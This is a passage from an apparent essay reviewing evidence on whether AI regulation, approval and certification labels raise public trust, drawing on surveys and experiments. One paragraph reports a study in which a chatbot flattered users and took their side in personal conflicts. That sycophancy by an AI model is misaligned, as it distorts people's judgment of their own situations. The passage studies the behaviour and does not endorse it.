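None of these authors wants people to trust bad systems, so they disagree less about trust as a goal than their titles suggest. They disagree more about distrust. Guitton and colleagues treat it as a bias that can lead people to put prejudice ahead of a proper assessment of risk, and Lobel wants to correct it where it is irrational. Bareis and Maggetti think it can also keep companies and governments in check. Laux and colleagues add that people whose group has suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust assurances that satisfy everyone else. Whether a government should calm distrust or act on it depends on why people feel it, which general surveys of trust in "AI" are unlikely to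 reveal.

They also disagree about who should decide how much trust a system deserves. Lobel relies on policymakers who compare machines with people and then educate the public. Laux and colleagues object to leaving the decision to experts and developers, and report that much of the literature favours giving citizens more say. Better data would not settle this, because two people can agree that a program gets one application in ten wrong and still disagree about whether that is acceptable.

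The practical consequences are clearest for human oversight. Suppose tests confirm that the recruiter catches only one error in ten. On Lobel's approach, the employer should ask whether the program would do better without her, whereas on Laux and colleagues' approach, her review has to become effective before the employer may use it to win applicants' trust.

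## What the evidence shows about rules and trust

Surveys leave little doubt that most people want AI regulated, but that doesn't mean they will trust it more once it is. Far fewer studies test whether rules raise trust. People can also come to trust AI more without good reason, and hardly any of these studies can show whether the extra trust is warranted.

### Demand for rules

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and only 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but it found majorities for more regulation among Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) as well as Democrats (74%).

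Many people seem to want rules for a technology they already like and use, so these figures may not measure only distrust. Among frequent AI users, 62% wanted more regulation, although more of them felt hopeful about AI (40%) than anxious (26%). Of the people who said they love the technology, 57% also wanted more regulation. Guitton and colleagues may still be right that distrust drives regulation.

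Navigator Research also asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Nearly half (48%) chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency, and 21% chose the AI companies, while 17% trusted none of the options. A new law is unlikely to reassure people who trust nobody to enforce it, even if they want the law.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 to see who supports AI regulation. Support was higher among people who trusted the government more and lower among people who trusted AI companies and AI technology more. A law that raised trust in AI might therefore weaken support for regulation, though a survey taken at one time can't show whether that would happen. Demand for rules is a poor guide to their effect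 on trust, because the people who want them tend to trust AI less to begin with.

Respondents in *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) put laws by national authorities among the most important measures for increasing trust in AI, alongside transparent communication by AI providers and education. These answers are predictions, and people do not always predict their own reactions well. The respondents also rated their knowledge of AI as low, so many might never hear of a law that passed.

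Other evidence links trust to people's beliefs about existing law. *Trust in and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* uses a model in which the strongest driver of trust is the belief that current laws and regulations are adequate to keep AI safe. A government can't legislate that belief, and the influence could run the other way, since someone who thinks AI is harmless will probably think the current laws are good enough.

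Comparisons between countries don't reveal much about a law's effect either, because countries differ in too many other ways. AEI's *Weird reactions to privacy regulation* reports that EU membership was associated with about 6 percent more confidence that AI firms would protect personal data, possibly because of the EU's data protection regulation. On trust in AI more generally, however, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) ranks India and Nigeria highest and Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia comparatively low.

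### Experiments on approval and certification

A legislature can't pass a law for a random half of the population, so to separate cause from effect, researchers run experiments in which they describe a safeguard to some participants and not to others. Few such experiments concern AI, and the ones below test official approval or a certificate for a single product, which is much narrower than a law like the AI Act.

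The largest study is by Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each participant chose between six pairs of possible visits and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. The researchers randomly varied how well the AI performed, who had approved it and whether a clinician was present. The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit.

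| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI performs about as well as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI performs about as well as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
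| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

The results for trust closely matched those for choice. So federal approval raises trust, but no more than a certificate from a famous private hospital does, and only about a third as much as excellent performance does.

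That comparison may understate the effect of approval. Participants learned separately how well the AI performed, so the 11 points measure what approval adds when people already know its performance. Real patients usually don't know this, so they might rely on approval as a sign of quality. But Bracic and colleagues point out that real patients rarely receive information about governance either, and safeguards can't reassure patients who haven't heard of them.

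Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, found a larger effect among 340 American patients. Participants compared two labels side by side for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. When a label mentioned regulatory approval, they were 19.3 percentage points more likely to say they would trust that device more. This was the largest effect among the eight kinds of information tested, ahead of high performance (16.6 points) and oversight by a health care provider (15.5 points).

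When the same participants rated labels one at a time, the effect of approval on trust was less clear. Approval raised the odds of a more favourable answer to "I would trust the results from this AI device" by 26%, but the margin of error ran from a 2% fall to a 64% rise. Approval clearly reduced doubts about the device and increased willingness to use it. Zhu and colleagues adjusted the 26% figure for how credible people found the label. Approval also improved that credibility, so its full effect on trust may be larger.

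Their participants were unusually well educated, with more than three-quarters holding at least a bachelor's degree. Approval raised trust by 25 points among people who read health information easily, but by only 14 among those who found it harder, so approval might raise trust less among the general public.

In a German experiment, certification had no detectable effect on trust in an AI financial adviser. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality, a second got one certified by TÜV, an organisation known in Germany for its car inspections, a third got one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences, and a fourth got a human adviser. Average trust on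 a five-point scale was 3.16 for the AI with no information, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the one with a proof. The differences between the three AI advisers accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in trust and could easily be due to chance.

The investment's outcome did change people's trust. Tausch and colleagues told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust afterwards differed substantially between the two groups. Each group was reacting to a single outcome, which the text attributed partly to the market, so the difference doesn't show that they judged the adviser well.

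The certificate probably had less effect in the study because the description of the certified adviser also warned that certification did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly. The warning was honest, and a real regulator might have to give a similar one, but few sellers would put it next to the seal.

An earlier experiment suggests that a seal's effect depends on who issues it. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Seals may therefore do least for people who are suspicious of institutions in general, the group governments most want to reassure.

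Labels worked better in the three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). A simple certification label increased trust in AI and the intention to use it, and a label listing the principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. This matters for lawmakers because, under the AI Act, high-risk systems will carry the CE mark, while most software will not need it. A recruiter who learns to look for the mark on her candidate-ranking program might start to doubt a harmless scheduling tool that lacks it.

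Part of the disagreement between these studies may come from whether people compared products or judged one at a time. Approval had its clearest effects when people compared an approved product with an unapproved one. The effects were weaker or absent when people judged a single product, except in de Almeida and colleagues' first experiment. Zhu and colleagues consider the single rating closer to real life, since patients typically consider one device. The recruiter also has only one product to judge, because her employer has already bought the program. If comparison does strengthen the effect, approval may influence the employer, who compares products, more than the recruiter, who has to use the one chosen.

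### What happens when safeguards are missing

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) had 1,198 people in the UK read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some versions officials did the work, and in others AI did it more efficiently. Other versions added a problem: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could not fully challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

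Efficiency alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel they were losing control. Each of the added problems lowered trust below its level in the version with human officials. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and between 66% and 71% of respondents then wanted less AI in government.

Law can address two of these problems by giving people rights to an explanation and to an appeal. Wuttke and colleagues showed that trust falls when people learn that they can't challenge a decision, but they didn't show that such rights would raise trust. They measured trust in government rather than in AI, and none of their versions described a law. People who had always assumed that they could appeal might not feel any more trusting on hearing that a law guarantees it.

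### The case of early aviation

People sometimes cite early American aviation as a case where a law created confidence. In the early 1920s no federal agency licensed pilots or inspected aircraft, and industry leaders asked for regulation, arguing that its absence deterred passengers and investors. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave both tasks to the Department of Commerce, and air travel grew quickly over the next few years.

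The aviation case shows that an industry can want rules for commercial reasons, but it is weak evidence that rules create trust, because other things also helped aviation. Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic in 1927 made flying wildly popular, aircraft improved, and contracts to carry mail gave airlines a steady income. The claim about frightened passengers came largely from people with something to sell, and there were no opinion polls to check it. Aviation also differs from much of AI because the public hears about crashes and could judge whether flying had become safer, whereas it doesn't hear about a good applicant whom a program ranked too low.

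Some British professionals now describe AI in similar terms. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* cites a study in which a large majority of general practitioners saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. It adds that many police forces have lacked the confidence to use newer biometric technology without proper safeguards. However, a doctor may avoid AI because she fears being blamed for its mistakes. In that case, a clear liability rule would substitute for trust instead of creating it.

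### Whether the trust is warranted

The rash scanner, the heart app and the investment adviser were all imaginary, so nobody can say whether people were right to trust them. To detect overtrust, researchers need a system whose faults they know.

In a 2016 experiment of this kind, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, and for half of them it visibly lost its way. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an exit they didn't know, instead of leaving by the door they had come in through. In a 2015 experiment, Maha Salem and colleagues had a home robot ask 40 people to do odd things, such as pour orange juice into a potted plant. People who had seen the robot malfunction rated it as less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the others. The participants in these experiments may have assumed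 that no university would endanger them, and the robots have little in common with current AI. Still, Salem's result suggests that questionnaires about trust may not predict how people behave.

The same gap appears with chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to an AI system about a real conflict in their own lives. The system tended to flatter them and take their side. Some people saw no label, and others saw one of three labels of increasing severity. The mildest, which only disclosed that the system was AI, made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels, which warned about flattery or its effects, lowered trust in the system's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. These effects are small, and the labels had even less effect on how far the system's advice swayed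 people. This fits Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues' view that awareness measures have limited influence.

The AI Act's duty to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with a machine resembles the weakest of these labels. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that such disclosure may even deepen trust. Its main example is Replika, a chatbot openly marketed as an "AI friend", whose users became attached to it when they felt that it supported them. But people who download an AI friend are unlikely to be typical chatbot users, and they may have become attached despite the disclosure rather than because of it. The experiment with labels gives more reason to expect that simple disclosure has no effect on trust.

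Medical advice is a more dangerous case. Bracic and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shekar and others, who found that people overtrust AI-generated medical advice even when its accuracy is low. Official approval could keep bad products off the market, but it could also make people less careful with those that remain. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, approval lowered by 37% the odds that participants would want a second opinion. Skipping a second opinion saves time if the device is right, but a second opinion might catch an irregular heartbeat that the device missed.

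OwnYourAI, a company that summarises AI research for businesses, describes findings that people lose more trust in an unreliable system if it was certified, because the certificate had raised their expectations. This loss of trust is justified, but it comes only after the system has failed, and it may make people doubt other certificates that deserve trust.

Someone other than the user must therefore do the checking. Surveys across several countries by Verhoest and colleagues offer some support for this, finding that regulatory regimes perform better when the actors within them take a "trust but verify" attitude to one another. Their evidence concerns political, administrative and regulatory actors, not the people who use a product, and it rests on perceptions of performance. But regulators and companies can demand test records, which the recruiter and her applicants can't. Her trust in the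 ranking program could be warranted without her checking it herself, provided that an inspector has been vigilant.

### A proposal for independent certification

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) want independent certifiers to do this checking. Their "trust gap" is the lack of any outside signal that would show buyers a company's efforts to make its AI responsible. They compare AI to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones refuse to pay extra for any. A firm that spends heavily on safety then earns nothing for it. Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because competitors and lawyers can use a firm's admissions of weakness against it, and firms that keep quiet avoid that risk.

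Certifiers would base their decisions on a system's effects in actual use, rather than on a model's test scores before release. When tested alone, the recruiter's program makes 10 errors in 100 rankings. When the firm uses it, nine errors remain because she catches one, so certifiers would also see that her oversight adds very little. They would look for evidence of benefit as well, so the employer would have to show that applicants are better off than before the firm bought the program.

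This would tie the certificate more closely to what makes a system deserve trust. It is unclear whether the public would respond, given the mixed results for seals, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues may not need it to, since they also have investors and corporate buyers in mind. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. But only 27% felt they had the in-house expertise to judge such practices, so investors like these have a reason to read a certificate closely.

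Americans would probably like the idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which they preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to companies' self-assessments, and even to direct government testing. But if developers pay the certifiers and can choose among them, the certifiers will have the same reason to be lenient that Laux and colleagues saw in the draft AI Act. People might then trust the certificate because it looks independent, which is the kind of overtrust it was meant to prevent.
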